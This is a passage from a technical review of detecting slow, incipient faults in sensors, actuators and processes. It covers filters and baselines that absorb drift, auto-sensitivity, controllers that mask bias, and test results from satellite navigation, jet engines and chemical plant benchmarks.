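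For the one-state filter, we can find the worst case by hand. Combining the two equations above gives εₖ = εₖ₋₁ + L · νₖ, so the final error is L times the sum of the innovations. For a given sum, the squares add up to the least when all the innovations are equal. The worst fault therefore holds the average innovation at some constant c, which it does by starting with a small step of c and then growing by L · c per sample. After n samples,

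failure mode slope = (L · c · n)/(c · √n/σ) = L · σ · √n

The slope grows without limit, and a fault that lasts 100 times as long can cause ten times the error while producing the same amount of evidence. An ordinary ramp comes close to this worst case because its innovation is nearly constant after the first few hundred samples.

In the running example with L at 0.01, the estimate is off by about 10σ after 10,000 samples, and λ² is about 100. A detector that sums squared innovations can't reliably detect this error, because on healthy data the total has a standard deviation of √(2n), or about 141. Nam and colleagues likewise note that detection gets worse as measurement noise accumulates. Squaring also discards the sign of the innovations, and a consistent sign is the main trace of a slow fault. A plain sum of the same innovations would be about ten standard deviations from zero, if the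 filter's model of healthy behaviour is right.

Healthy sensors limit the slope because their readings conflict with the faulty one's. A satellite receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. In simulations with six satellites in view, Tanıl and colleagues found that the slope levelled off when one or two were faulty, leaving at least four healthy. With three or more faulty, it kept climbing. Inertial sensors slowed the climb, but the filter uses satellite data to correct them, so the fault eventually corrupted them too.

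### Models that use the drifting sensor as an input

A frozen model can also follow a fault if it uses the reading it is supposed to check. Nuclear power plants have considered using such models to check sensor calibration without taking the sensors out of service. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008), a study commissioned by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concentrates on a type that estimates each sensor's reading from the readings of all the sensors in a group, including its own. The model compares the current readings with stored healthy records and averages those records, giving more weight to similar ones. If one sensor drifts upwards, records in which it read higher get more weight, so the model's estimate for that sensor also rises.

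The auto-sensitivity, S, is the share of a sensor's drift that reappears in the model's estimate of that sensor. If the sensor drifts by Δ, the estimate moves by S · Δ, and the residual is

Δ − S · Δ = (1 − S) · Δ

If the estimate has an uncertainty of U, the drift shows only once (1 − S) · Δ exceeds U. This gives

detectable drift = U/(1 − S)

In an NRC example, a model has an uncertainty of 1% and an auto-sensitivity of 0.2, so the detectable drift is 1.25%. At an auto-sensitivity of 0.9, it would be 10%. At 1, the estimate follows the sensor completely, so no drift is detectable.

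The simplest model of this kind is the average of several sensors that measure the same thing. With three sensors, the auto-sensitivity is one third. If one of them drifts up by 3%, the average rises by 1%, so the faulty sensor has a residual of 2% and each healthy sensor has a residual of −1%. NRC calls this spillover onto the healthy sensors cross-sensitivity, and it can make a healthy sensor look faulty. If all three sensors drift together, the average moves with them and every residual stays at zero.

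Testing accuracy on healthy data doesn't reveal the problem, because a model that copied each reading would have no error and an auto-sensitivity of 1. Engineers can leave a sensor out of its own estimate, which brings the auto-sensitivity to zero but usually increases the uncertainty. Leaving it out lowers the smallest detectable drift only if the uncertainty grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − S), where S is the original auto-sensitivity.

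Unlike an updating baseline, auto-sensitivity hides the same share of a sudden fault as of a slow one. When both are present, their effects multiply. With an auto-sensitivity of 0.2 and a gain of 0.01, the adjusted residual in the running example settles at 0.08σ instead of 0.1σ.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller measures an output, compares it with a set point and adjusts its command to close the gap. Bull (2006) explains that in equipment that controls humidity, the display and the alarm usually rely on the same sensor as the controller, so if that sensor drifts, all three are wrong together. Bull therefore recommends a separate monitoring system with its own sensor.

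A one-line model of such a chamber shows how this happens:

xₖ₊₁ = a · xₖ + (1 − a) · uₖ

The true humidity x moves gradually towards the commanded level u, at a speed that depends on a number a between 0 and 1. The sensor reads y = x + f, where f is its bias. A controller with integral action changes u by G · (s − y) at each step, where s is the set point and G is a small gain. The command stops changing only when y equals s, so the true humidity must settle at s − f.

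If the set point is 50% and the sensor reads 3 points too high, the controller lowers the true humidity to 47%. The sensor then reads 50%, so the tracking error (the set point minus the reading) is zero, and an alarm on the tracking error does not go off. But a model of the healthy chamber that takes the controller's command as its input predicts 47%. The residual (the reading minus the prediction) is therefore 3 points, the full size of the fault.

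If the bias keeps growing by r per step, the command has to keep falling at the same rate, which requires a tracking error of size r/G. This is the same formula as for the updating baseline, except that here the controller absorbs the bias. A purely proportional controller, which sets its command to P times the tracking error, hides less of the bias. Once the chamber has settled, 1/(1 + P) of the bias remains visible in the reading, or a tenth when P is 9.

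In *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), the detectors for a controlled helicopter receive the controller's commands as well as the sensor readings, and in one experiment they found all three faults. The detectors still need an accurate model, though. Their residual still contains model mismatch, so the limits from the previous section apply.

A worn actuator can produce the same readings and commands as a biased sensor. Suppose the humidifier delivers 3 points less than commanded. The controller raises its command to 53%, and both the true humidity and the reading settle at 50%. If the humidifier is healthy but the sensor reads 3 points too low, the command also settles at 53% and the reading at 50%, but the true humidity is 53%. A residual based on the command is −3 points in both cases, so it shows that something is wrong but not whether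 the chamber is at the right humidity.

When an actuator wears, tracking typically stays close to normal until the controller saturates, meaning it reaches the limit of what it can command (Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*). Until then, the visible sign of the fault is the controller's extra effort. In plants with several connected loops, a fault can also spread. *Data-driven sensor fault diagnosis systems for linear feedback control loops* (2017) identifies both this spread and the apparent correction of the faulty reading as obstacles to diagnosing slow sensor faults.

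### How much harm an absorbed fault can do

Tanıl and colleagues point out that small, slowly growing faults are likely to go undetected but don't affect the estimate much. Lee and O'Laughlin make a similar argument for aircraft. A very slow satellite error, perhaps below 0.1 metres per second, escapes detection only if there are no spare satellites for a long time, perhaps an hour. By then the error in the measured distance to the satellite is at most 360 metres, and the horizontal position limit for the type of approach they studied is about 555 metres. The position error can be larger than the distance error if the satellites are badly placed. But they consider going that long without spare satellites unlikely, and they expect ground controllers to notice a slow error before it becomes dangerous.

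This argument assumes that something outside the filter limits how long the fault can grow. That is reasonable for a flight of a few hours using a satellite system that other people monitor, but much less so for a sensor that runs for years without an independent check. The type of fault also matters, because a controller that compensates for a worn actuator keeps the process at its set point until it saturates, while one that follows a biased sensor moves the process away from its set point from the start.

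## Methods built to reveal slow faults

A detector that only checks whether a residual stays within a band can't tell a slow fault from a slow change in model error. To tell them apart, engineers have to add something, such as a second reference, extra sensors, a deliberate disturbance or an instrument known to be accurate. Each method is only as reliable as the assumption it makes about the machine.

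### Learning the fault as it grows

Demetriou and Polycarpou estimate the fault itself. They treat it as an unknown function of the machine's state and commands, multiplied by a profile that describes its growth. With x for the state and u for the command, the machine's rate of change is

ẋ = g(x, u) + η(x, u) + β(t − T₀) · φ(x, u)

Here g is the known model, η is the model mismatch and φ is the effect of the fully developed fault. The profile β is zero until the fault starts at time T₀, then rises towards one as 1 − exp(−a(t − T₀)), where a sets how fast it rises.

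An online approximator, often a small neural network, runs beside the known model and starts with an output of zero. It learns only while the residual is outside a dead zone, the range that noise and model mismatch could explain, and adjusts its weights to account for the excess. Its output then serves as the alarm and shows how the fault depends on operating conditions. The approximator absorbs the fault into a separate term that engineers can read.

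But a slow fault still has to grow beyond the dead zone. In the earlier example of the sugar-factory valve, an alarm is certain only once wear adds more than 1% to the flow. If the fully developed fault adds 10%, reaching 1% takes 105 days when a is 0.001 per day, and almost three years when a is 0.0001 per day. A fault that levels off at 0.8% might never cause an alarm.

The dead zone also has to be wide enough, because if the real mismatch exceeds its assumed bound, the approximator learns the mismatch and its output falsely indicates a fault. Zhang, Polycarpou and Parisini (2010), in *Fault diagnosis of a class of nonlinear uncertain systems with Lipschitz nonlinearities*, explain that they need known bounds on the mismatch to distinguish its effects from those of a fault. Their detectability condition contains the same factor of two as the conditions above. Their analysis covers only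 abrupt faults.

Keliris, Polycarpou and Parisini (2015), in *An Integrated Learning and Filtering Approach for Fault Diagnosis*, narrow the dead zone by learning the model mismatch η during a period assumed to be free of faults and subtracting it from the residual. If wear has already begun, the method learns it as part of η and measures later wear relative to an already worn system.

After an alarm, Keliris and colleagues' system starts two more models, one that assumes a process fault and one that assumes a sensor fault. It fits each model to the fault and rejects a model if its residual exceeds its threshold. Because the method identifies the fault type by elimination, it requires that only one type be present. Keliris and colleagues allow process faults to grow gradually but assume that sensor faults begin abruptly, even if the bias changes afterwards. Their proofs therefore don't cover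 a sensor that starts to drift gradually while the machine wears.

### Comparing distributions of residuals

Some faults change the spread of the residual more than its average. Backlash in a valve leaves the flow too high after closing movements and too low after opening ones, so the errors largely cancel when averaged. A detector can catch such changes by comparing the whole distribution of recent residuals with one stored from healthy operation.

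A common measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart. Youssef, Delpha and Diallo, in *Performances Theoretical Model-Based Optimization for Incipient Fault Detection with KL Divergence*, use a symmetric version. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

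D = ½ · [σ₂²/σ₁² + σ₁²/σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)² · (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) − 2]

If the healthy residual has mean zero and standard deviation σ, a fault that shifts the mean by 0.5σ gives D = ½ · [1 + 1 + 0.25 · 2 − 2] = 0.25.

The detector estimates the recent mean and spread from a window of n readings, so its estimate of D is almost never zero, even on a healthy machine. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the estimate exceeds about 18.4/n by chance in one window out of 10,000. The table shows roughly how many readings a window needs for various changes to reach that threshold.

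| Change in the residual | Divergence | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.1σ | 0.010 | 1,840 |
| Mean shifts by 0.5σ | 0.25 | 74 |
| Standard deviation grows by 10% | 0.018 | 1,010 |
| Standard deviation grows by 20% | 0.067 | 274 |

In the running example, where the fault grows by 0.001σ per sample, the divergence computed over a window of 400 readings typically raises an alarm after about 415 samples. The detector matched to a ramp took 422, so the divergence is not much faster when a fault only shifts the mean. Its advantage is that it also reacts to changes in spread.

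*Incipient Fault Detection and Diagnosis Based on Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Harmouche, Delpha and Diallo, 2014) describes simulations in which the divergence detected small faults that distance-based criteria missed. However, *Incipient fault amplitude estimation using KL divergence with a probabilistic approach* reports that estimating the divergence numerically causes many false alarms and missed detections when the fault's effect is slight.

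The threshold is also hard to choose. Earlier work set it two standard deviations above the average healthy divergence, which Youssef and colleagues call arbitrary. They instead choose the threshold that minimises the sum of the false alarm and missed detection probabilities. Two standard deviations is about right when the fault and the noise have equal power, but weaker faults need a lower threshold and still produce more errors. Engineers using this method therefore have to decide in advance what size of fault to look for, even though a slow fault grows through a range of sizes.

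All of this assumes that the healthy distribution has not changed since the engineers stored it. If warm juice shifts the mean residual by 0.5σ, the divergence is 0.25, the same as for an equal shift caused by wear, so a more sensitive comparison detects both sooner.

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) applies the divergence to the innovations of a Kalman filter to catch attackers who keep each innovation within its normal limits. A slow fault is harder to catch this way because the filter absorbs most of it first. In the running example, an average innovation of 0.1σ remains, and detecting it takes 1,840 readings, as shown in the table's first row.

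### Estimating the physical parameter

To detect fouling, engineers can estimate the heat transfer coefficient, U, instead of watching a residual. They calculate the delivered heat, Q, from the liquid's flow and temperature rise, then compute U = Q/(A · ΔT), where A is the heat transfer area and ΔT is the temperature difference driving the transfer. A given amount of fouling lowers U by the same amount at every load, whereas the residual in delivered heat varies with load even when the fouling hasn't changed.

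The method assumes that only the chosen parameters can change, so errors elsewhere distort their estimates. If the flow meter drifts until it reads 3% low, the calculated Q and U are also 3% low, and a clean heater appears fouled.

The problem gets worse with more parameters. *Integration of On-Line and Off-Line Diagnostic Algorithms for Aircraft Engine Health Management* (Kobayashi and Simon, 2007) simulates a large turbofan with ten health parameters: an efficiency and a flow capacity for each of five components. With only seven sensors, many combinations of parameter values fit the readings. The paper's Kalman filter produces an estimate that fits them well while changing little from the previous estimate.

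In early trials, the estimated flow capacities of the fan and the low-pressure turbine moved in the opposite direction to the true ones, so Kobayashi and Simon let each parameter change only in the direction that wear normally moves it. Over 300 samples, spaced a few flights or days apart, the filter then tracked three of the five components well, but its errors for the fan and the low-pressure turbine kept growing. The model's outputs still matched the engine throughout, because the filter optimises that match, so a small residual is weak evidence that the estimated parameters are correct.

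Engineers can manage this ambiguity but can't remove it without more measurements. NASA slides on engine monitoring describe choosing a set of tuning parameters that minimises the average squared error in the quantities of interest. *A Kullback–Leibler divergence method for input–system–state identification* (Impraimakis, 2025) addresses a related problem, which is that different starting guesses lead to different estimates. The method runs the estimation from several guesses and keeps the result whose final distribution diverges least from the initial one. This favours the run that revised its starting guess least, which could be the wrong choice if the machine has changed a lot.

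### Two references at different speeds

An updating baseline absorbs a slow fault by shifting with it, so an obvious remedy is to keep the original reference too and monitor the difference between them. In the running example, a baseline with a gain of 0.01 scatters by about 0.07σ on a healthy machine. If the alarm threshold is five times that scatter, the difference crosses it after about 455 samples and keeps growing. Satellite navigation uses a related method called solution separation, which compares position estimates made with and without a suspect satellite.

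Harmless ageing also adds to the difference. Kobayashi and Simon let their simulated engine age without any fault and compared it with an on-board model frozen at the engine's original condition. The system sounds an alarm if either of two signals crosses its threshold, and the first crossing came at around sample 30 of 300. With a frozen model, the system would therefore have signalled a fault for about nine tenths of the healthy engine's life. Raising the thresholds would have stopped the false alarms, but the system would then have missed more faults while the engine was new.

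When Kobayashi and Simon periodically fed the estimated health parameters into the on-board model, both signals stayed nearly flat. The smallest sensor bias the system could detect also hardly changed as the engine aged. For one compressor pressure sensor, it was 1.3 standard deviations at samples 100, 200 and 300. The system never detected a bias in the engine's inlet pressure sensor, because it uses that reading to correct both the measured and the predicted pressures.

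These results are encouraging for sudden faults, but they provide little evidence about slow ones. The health estimates came from healthy sensors, and the biases were already at full size when the test began. In service, a slowly growing bias would also affect the health estimates. Because the filter adjusts ten parameters to match seven sensors, it could probably fit much of the bias as wear.

*An Integrated Architecture for Aircraft Engine Performance Monitoring and Fault Diagnostics* (Rinehart and Simon, 2015) describes a system with two engine models that are updated at different rates. One tunes itself continuously. The other receives those tuning values only periodically, so it represents the engine's recent condition, and the system detects faults by comparing sensor readings with this slower model. Rinehart and Simon tested the system on the ground, on a C-17 transport aircraft engine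 with bleed valves deliberately set to the wrong position. It identified these faults in steady running, misclassified some during changes of power, and gave no false alarms in the fault-free runs. But they had adjusted the thresholds until fault-free test data produced no false alarms, so that result isn't an independent measure of the false alarm rate.

Detectors that update as they run are designed to detect abrupt changes. A slow fault adds to the residual only the amount it has grown since the last update, which may be very little.

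A pair of running averages shows what such a system can separate. If the fast one has a gain of 0.01 and the slow one a gain of 0.001, their difference on a steady ramp settles at

r · (1/0.001 − 1/0.01) = 900 · r

On a healthy machine the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.06σ, so a threshold of five standard deviations is 0.3σ. The running example crosses this threshold after about 520 samples. Healthy ageing at a tenth of the example's rate produces a difference of only 0.09σ, so it rarely causes an alarm.

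The pair therefore separates changes by speed, with the dividing line at about 0.00034σ per sample. This works if faults grow faster than healthy machines age, which Tveten and Stakkeland also assumed for their ship motors. If a fault grows at 0.0002σ per sample, the average difference never reaches the threshold, however large the fault becomes. If a healthy machine ages unusually fast, perhaps because it works harder than others, the pair raises a false alarm.

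### Disturbing the machine on purpose

The detectors described so far rely on data from normal operation. An engineer can instead apply a test input chosen so that a fault and a model error produce different responses.

Suppose a healthy actuator moves a valve one point for each point of command, and a worn one moves it only 0.95 points. The position reading also has a constant offset of unknown size. While the command stays fixed, wear and the offset can have the same effect on the reading. If the engineer changes the command by Δu, the reading changes by Δu for the healthy actuator and by 0.95 · Δu for the worn one, because the offset cancels out.

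If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 points, the change between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.2. The possible responses of the two actuators stop overlapping when 0.05 · Δu exceeds 0.4, which takes a step of more than 8 points. Nikoukhah and Campbell call an input that separates the responses in this way a proper auxiliary signal in *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection in Uncertain Sampled-Data Systems*. It guarantees detection because no response can fit both the healthy and the faulty model.

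Smaller faults require larger disturbances to detect. Detecting the same wear when only 1% of the motion is lost would take a step of more than 40 points, which many plants could not tolerate during production. Nikoukhah, Campbell and Drake (2010), in *An active approach for detection of incipient faults*, treat the system with a drifted parameter as a second model and design the test signal for the limit as the drift approaches zero. This suits early detection, when nobody knows the size of the fault.

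*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) takes a related approach. It scores a control input by the divergence between the test results expected with a given fault and those expected without it. A second score adds up the divergences between the results expected with that fault and those expected with each of the other possible faults, since an input that exposes a fault may not show which fault it is.

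Model mismatch also limits what test inputs can reveal. If engineers know the actuator's healthy response only to within 1% either way, they can be certain of wear only once it exceeds 2%, and a larger step doesn't lower that threshold. Test inputs are useful for finding multiplicative faults such as lost effectiveness, but they don't reveal a constant sensor bias, which cancels along with the offset. To find a bias, engineers need to know the true value of what the sensor measures.

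### Calibration and inspection

Scheduled calibration provides that true value without a model of the plant. *A Methodology for Online Sensor Recalibration*, by Ramuhalli, Muhlheim and colleagues, describes the manual procedure for sensors in nuclear plants. A technician applies a series of known inputs, records the sensor's output at each one and draws up a new calibration curve. In their example, the technician calibrates a pressure transmitter at five points across its range.

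Calibration can reveal even slow drift, because the technician measures the total error rather than its growth. The error can reach roughly the drift rate times the interval between checks before anyone notices it. A pH sensor that drifts by 0.0035 units a day would be off by up to about 0.1 units with monthly calibration, and by up to 1.9 units with the interval of about 18 months used for some safety-related nuclear transmitters.

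Inspection also reveals wear and fouling. A technician who opens a heat exchanger can see the deposits even if the controller has kept every temperature at its set point.

Calibrating against a faulty standard can introduce the standard's error into every sensor that technicians check against it. Calibration can also miss errors that occur only under operating conditions. Ramuhalli and colleagues add that most sensors turn out not to need recalibration, and that handling them unnecessarily risks damaging them.

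They therefore propose a version that runs during operation. A neural network predicts one sensor's reading from the others, and a residual above 1% of the sensor's range counts as drift. The system then uses the network's prediction in place of a known input and corrects the calibration near the current operating point. On data from a laboratory flow loop, they report an accuracy above 95% for both prediction and correction. However, the calibration again depends on a model, so any error in the prediction carries over into the corrected sensor's readings.

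### Instrument drift or process change

Before a system automatically corrects a sensor, it has to establish that the sensor has drifted and the process hasn't. Ramuhalli and colleagues attribute a deviation from prediction to drift if only one sensor deviates, and to the process if several deviate at once.

Cross-sensitivity between sensors can break this rule. So can sensors that age together, because their shared drift looks like a process change. The US regulator has approved online monitoring for groups of redundant sensors, but it still requires calibration at some maximum interval to guard against shared drift.

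The rule also doesn't cover cases where the process and an instrument drift at the same time. Eydam, Furtner and colleagues point out in *Differentiation between Process and Equipment Drifts in Chemical Plants* (2025) that this is the typical case. If operators mistake an instrument's drift for a process change, they adjust a process that was running correctly, and product quality suffers.

Eydam and colleagues list the drifts that could occur and model how each would move the measurements. They then sort real data into clusters and match each cluster to a modelled drift. Each drift's direction runs from the centre of the drift-free cluster to the centre of that drift's cluster. When a new point falls outside every cluster, they treat it as a probable combination of drifts and split its displacement into components along the known directions.

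Suppose gas bubbles in a valve lower the density reading by 1 unit and raise the instrument's measurement gain by 2, while a real fall in density lowers the reading by 2 and leaves the gain unchanged. A new point has a density reading 5 units below normal and a gain 4 above. Bubbles, a real change or any mixture of them could explain the density reading alone. But only bubbles change the gain, so their effect must be twice the modelled one, which accounts for 2 of the 5 units of density. The other 3 come from a real fall in density, one and a half times the modelled one.

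In general, separating n drifts requires n signals that respond to them in independent ways. A second humidity sensor would therefore show whether the chamber described earlier has a worn humidifier or a biased sensor. Modern instruments often record signals about their own condition, such as the measurement gain and the signal-to-noise ratio, and Eydam and colleagues use these as the additional signals needed to separate the drifts.

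Their procedure for splitting a displacement picks the drift direction closest to parallel with it, subtracts the matching part and repeats this on the remainder. Unless the drift directions are at right angles, the first step can subtract too much. In the example, it would attribute 2.6 doses to bubbles instead of 2. Solving for all the drifts together avoids this error, and Eydam and colleagues do so when they split a combined drift in their case study.

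Eydam and colleagues studied a control valve in a working chemical plant, which carries a fluid with abrasive solids and sometimes gas bubbles. They considered four drifts (more bubbles, more solids, lower density and higher density) and used four signals. Only bubbles and lower density formed separate clusters in the data, so they took the directions for the other two from theory. The method found several combinations of drifts, including bubbles together with lower density. It can therefore run on real plant data, but the study gives no error rates, so it's hard to judge how often the diagnosis is right.

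Toubakh (2015), in *Automated On-line Early Fault Diagnosis of Wind Turbines*, also uses direction to find the cause of a drift. His classifier compares a fixed class of normal data with an evolving class of recent data. He uses the distance between them to detect drift, and the angle to identify which of two blade-angle sensors is responsible, or whether both are.

Eydam and colleagues' method can't correctly identify an unlisted drift, because the calculation would express it as a mixture of the listed ones. The method also requires independent drifts and a process that runs steadily at one set point, and Eydam and colleagues acknowledge that most chemical plants don't meet these requirements. Even in a suitable plant, a slow drift begins inside the drift-free cluster, so the method can identify its cause only after the drift exceeds normal variation.

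## Controlled tests with faults of known size and growth rate

On a machine in service, engineers rarely know when a slow fault began or how quickly it grew, so they can't measure the detection delay. In a controlled test, they add the fault themselves, to a simulation or to recorded data, and measure how long the alarm takes to go off. They can then vary the fault's growth rate and size separately to see which makes it hard to detect.

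### Satellite errors that grow at a steady rate

Lee and O'Laughlin, of the MITRE Corporation, ran such a test on the satellite and inertial navigation system described earlier. Their simulated aircraft flew straight and level at 500 knots from near Los Angeles. After an hour, which gave the Kalman filter time to settle, they switched off two satellites and introduced a drift in the measured distance to a third. This typically left the faulty satellite and four healthy ones in view, so the receiver had almost no redundancy.

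The filter absorbs slow drifts, so a single innovation reveals little. Lee and O'Laughlin compared two methods that use other evidence. One of them, solution separation, runs several filters in parallel. One filter uses all the satellites, and each of the others leaves out a different one. A drifting satellite biases every filter that uses it but not the one that leaves it out, so the horizontal distance between that filter's position and the full filter's grows with the fault. An alarm sounds when the distance exceeds a threshold D, which engineers set so that false alarms occur at most once in 100,000 hours.

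This method guarantees a bound on the full estimate's error. Let A be the distance within which the reduced filter's estimate stays of the true position with 99.9% probability. As long as there is no alarm, the full estimate is within D of the reduced one, and therefore within D + A of the true position. This bound doesn't depend on how fast the fault grows, so it covers both slow and sudden errors, provided that only one satellite is faulty.

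The alternative, which the manufacturer Litton had built into a certified system, averages the innovations. The filter processes satellite data every 2.5 minutes, and Litton's method computes separate statistics from the latest innovations, their 10-minute average and their 30-minute average. Averaging twelve independent innovations over 30 minutes reduces the noise by a factor of about 3.5 but leaves a steady offset unchanged. An innovation that stays at two standard deviations is unremarkable in any single update, but in the 30-minute average it is 6.9 standard deviations, above the threshold of about 6.2 set by the permitted false alarm rate with five satellites. Because the method averages before it squares, it keeps the consistent sign that a sum of squared innovations would discard.

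Both methods took about the same time to detect each drift. Multiplying that time by the drift rate gives the error in the measured distance when the alarm was raised.

| Drift rate | Approximate delay | Range error at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 25 minutes | 150 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 10 minutes | 300 m |
| 2 m/s | 5 minutes | 600 m |

For the slowest drift, the 10-minute and 30-minute averages crossed the threshold, but the 2.5-minute statistic did not.

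The slowest drift went undetected for five times as long as the fastest, but it had reached only a quarter of the size when it was detected. Which drift is hardest to catch therefore depends on whether we measure the delay or the size at detection. For an aircraft on approach, the size of the error matters more than how long it has been present, so the fastest drift in the table was the most dangerous. In a process that loses a little product every hour, a long delay could be worse.

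The sizes are approximate because an alarm can sound only at an update. At 2 m/s the error grows by 300 metres between updates, so there might have been enough evidence for an alarm at any size between 300 and 600 metres. For the slowest drift this uncertainty is only 15 metres, so the order of the three rows doesn't change.

The delays also agree with the theory for a ramp in random noise, in which the delay is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the drift rate. A drift 20 times as fast should take about a seventh of the time to detect. In the simulations it took a fifth, but given the 2.5-minute steps, the true fraction could be anywhere from about a tenth to a quarter. With a plain threshold on a frozen residual, it would have taken a twentieth.

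### What the noise-free plots leave out

Lee and O'Laughlin plotted runs without measurement noise to see the effect of the drift alone. The thresholds still allow for noise, but the table gives each delay as a single number with no spread. With noise added, the statistic at the time shown would be about equally likely to be above or below the threshold.

Aviation requires detection with a probability of 99.9%. To exceed a threshold of 6.2 standard deviations with that probability, the fault's contribution has to reach about 9.3 standard deviations, which is 50% above the threshold. If the evidence builds up as it does for a ramp in random noise, this adds roughly 30% to the delay, so the slowest drift would take about 33 minutes to detect instead of 25.

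Confirming such a high probability by simulation takes many runs. Even if the method never missed a fault, it would take about 3,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Litton reported that its simulations confirmed satisfactory performance. Lee and O'Laughlin ran many simulations but could not confirm this, and said that doing so would take far more runs.

The number of healthy satellites had a larger effect than the choice of method. In a harder test, three satellites were missing and only three healthy ones remained in view. Solution separation took 32.5 minutes to detect a drift of 0.5 m/s that began ten minutes into this period, and averaging took 40 minutes. The range error had reached 975 and 1,200 metres by then, compared with 300 metres with four healthy satellites. The drift rate was the same in both tests, so the extra delay came from the loss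 of independent measurements, and perhaps partly from the later start.

An alarm doesn't restore accurate navigation either, because excluding the faulty satellite leaves the system with one fewer to work with. After the slowest drift, the error bound from solution separation grew to 1,700 metres, above the 555 metres allowed for the approach, and the approach would have been unavailable for almost 45 minutes. The averaging method gave a bound of just over 400 metres for the same event, but it uses a formula that Lee and O'Laughlin call ad hoc, without the proof that supports D + A.

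### Watching the rate instead of the level

In his Imperial College London thesis, *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems*, Bhatti (2007) judged both methods too slow for the worst-case drift. His alternative tracks how fast the test statistic is rising instead of waiting for it to reach a high level. In simulation, this cut the detection time for the worst-case drift by 40%.

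The detector is a second, small Kalman filter whose input is the averaged-innovation statistic. It estimates the statistic's value, velocity and acceleration, and raises an alarm when the velocity exceeds a threshold computed in advance. Subtracting successive values would also give a velocity, but a very noisy one, which is why differencing is a poor way to find a ramp. The filter smooths the noise as it estimates the velocity.

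Bhatti, Ochieng and Feng (2011), in *Performance of rate detector algorithms for an integrated GPS/INS system*, then tried the detector on real data from a van that drove repeatedly around the same route in Nottingham with a satellite receiver and a high-quality inertial unit. The original version did not work well. On fault-free data, the test statistic had an offset that was absent from the simulations, and the detector could not account for it. Adding a constant bias to the detector's model let it estimate and remove the offset.

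They then added a drift of 0.1 m/s to one satellite's signal in the recorded data and compared three detectors.

| Method | Delay | Range error at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged innovations | 320 seconds | 32 m |
| Solution separation | 250 seconds | 25 m |
| Rate detector with bias term | 40 seconds | 4 m |

The improvement is much larger than the 40% from simulation, but it comes from one drift on one drive of about an hour. Bhatti and colleagues added the bias term after seeing how the detector failed on real data. They don't report how often the revised version gives false alarms, which matters a great deal for a detector that reacts to an error of 4 metres.

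The two older methods took about 25 minutes to catch a drift of 0.1 m/s at MITRE, and four to five and a half minutes on the van. The United States had stopped deliberately degrading the civilian satellite signal in 2000, between the two studies, and the van had six to nine satellites in view. The drift rate alone is therefore a poor guide to detection time, which depends on how the drift compares with the healthy error and on how many independent measurements are available.

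Model mismatch caused the original rate detector to fail, but the mismatch was easy to correct because the offset was constant. If the offset had changed slowly during the drive, the detector would have had to distinguish that change from a fault.

### Small faults and slow faults in a simulated chemical plant

The satellite tests vary growth rate but use only ramps. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used to compare detectors since the 1990s, contains both slow faults and small abrupt ones. According to *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism for Fault Detection* (2024), the usual data set has 52 variables, most of them sampled every three minutes, and 21 faults that begin eight hours into the test data.

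Four of the faults, as listed in *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021), separate slowness from small effects particularly well.

| Fault | What changes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Temperature of one feed | Step |
| 9 | Temperature of the same feed | Random variation |
| 13 | Reaction kinetics | Slow drift |
| 15 | Cooling-water valve of the condenser | Sticking |

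Researchers routinely include fault 13, the slow one, when they compare detectors, but they often leave out faults 3, 9 and 15. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* excludes these three because earlier work had found no observable change in the data's mean or variance when they occur. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes that several studies call them unobservable or difficult to diagnose.

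Researchers leave out three of this plant's faults, which are a step that is at full size from the start, a random disturbance and a sticking valve. All three barely alter the measurements. Researchers keep fault 13, a slow drift in the reaction kinetics, which eventually has a clear effect on them. Slowness is therefore not the main obstacle to detection in this plant.

The plant's controllers may explain part of this. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) sorts the benchmark's faults by how well the control system compensates for them. For some faults, it compensates so well that the disturbance hardly affects the state of the process. A modest change in feed temperature could easily be one of these. The controllers would then compensate for a sudden change as well as a slow one, and the plant might not need an alarm for either.

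Scores on this benchmark usually don't show the detection delay. The detection rate is the share of faulty samples that a detector flags. Suppose a run continues for 40 hours, or 800 samples, after a drift begins. A detector that takes four hours to detect the drift and then flags every sample scores 90%. A detector that reacts at once to an abrupt fault but misses a tenth of the samples at random also scores 90%, though an operator would much prefer that result.

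Leaving out the hardest faults also raises the averages. *Explainability* (2021) excludes faults 3, 9 and 15 and reports average detection rates for principal component analysis, a standard method that compresses correlated measurements into a few combinations. The average is 61.77% for a statistic based on those combinations and 74.72% for one based on the residual, the part of the measurements that the combinations leave out. If a detector averaged 74.72% on 17 faults and missed three more almost completely, its average over all 20 would be about 64%.

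The three excluded faults may be detectable, despite their reputation. In *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, Bin Shams, Budman and Duever detected three Tennessee Eastman faults that earlier methods had missed, most likely these same three. They added up deviations over time in the variables relevant to each fault, though detection came with a significant delay. As the theory for random noise predicts, a small, persistent effect that is invisible in any one sample can become visible when deviations are added up over enough samples. However, they chose the variables with particular faults in mind. An operator who doesn't know which fault to expect would have to monitor many combinations of variables, and each one adds false alarms.

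### Mismatch on a simulated wind farm

When a detector is trained and tested on data from the same simulator, the test involves little model mismatch. In *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026) instead used a deliberately simple model to monitor a more detailed simulation of seven floating wind turbines. They injected nine faults, one at a time, at an average wind speed of 13 metres a second. Their detector caught six of them, with a false alarm rate of about 0.08%.

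All three missed faults were abrupt errors in a sensor's scale:

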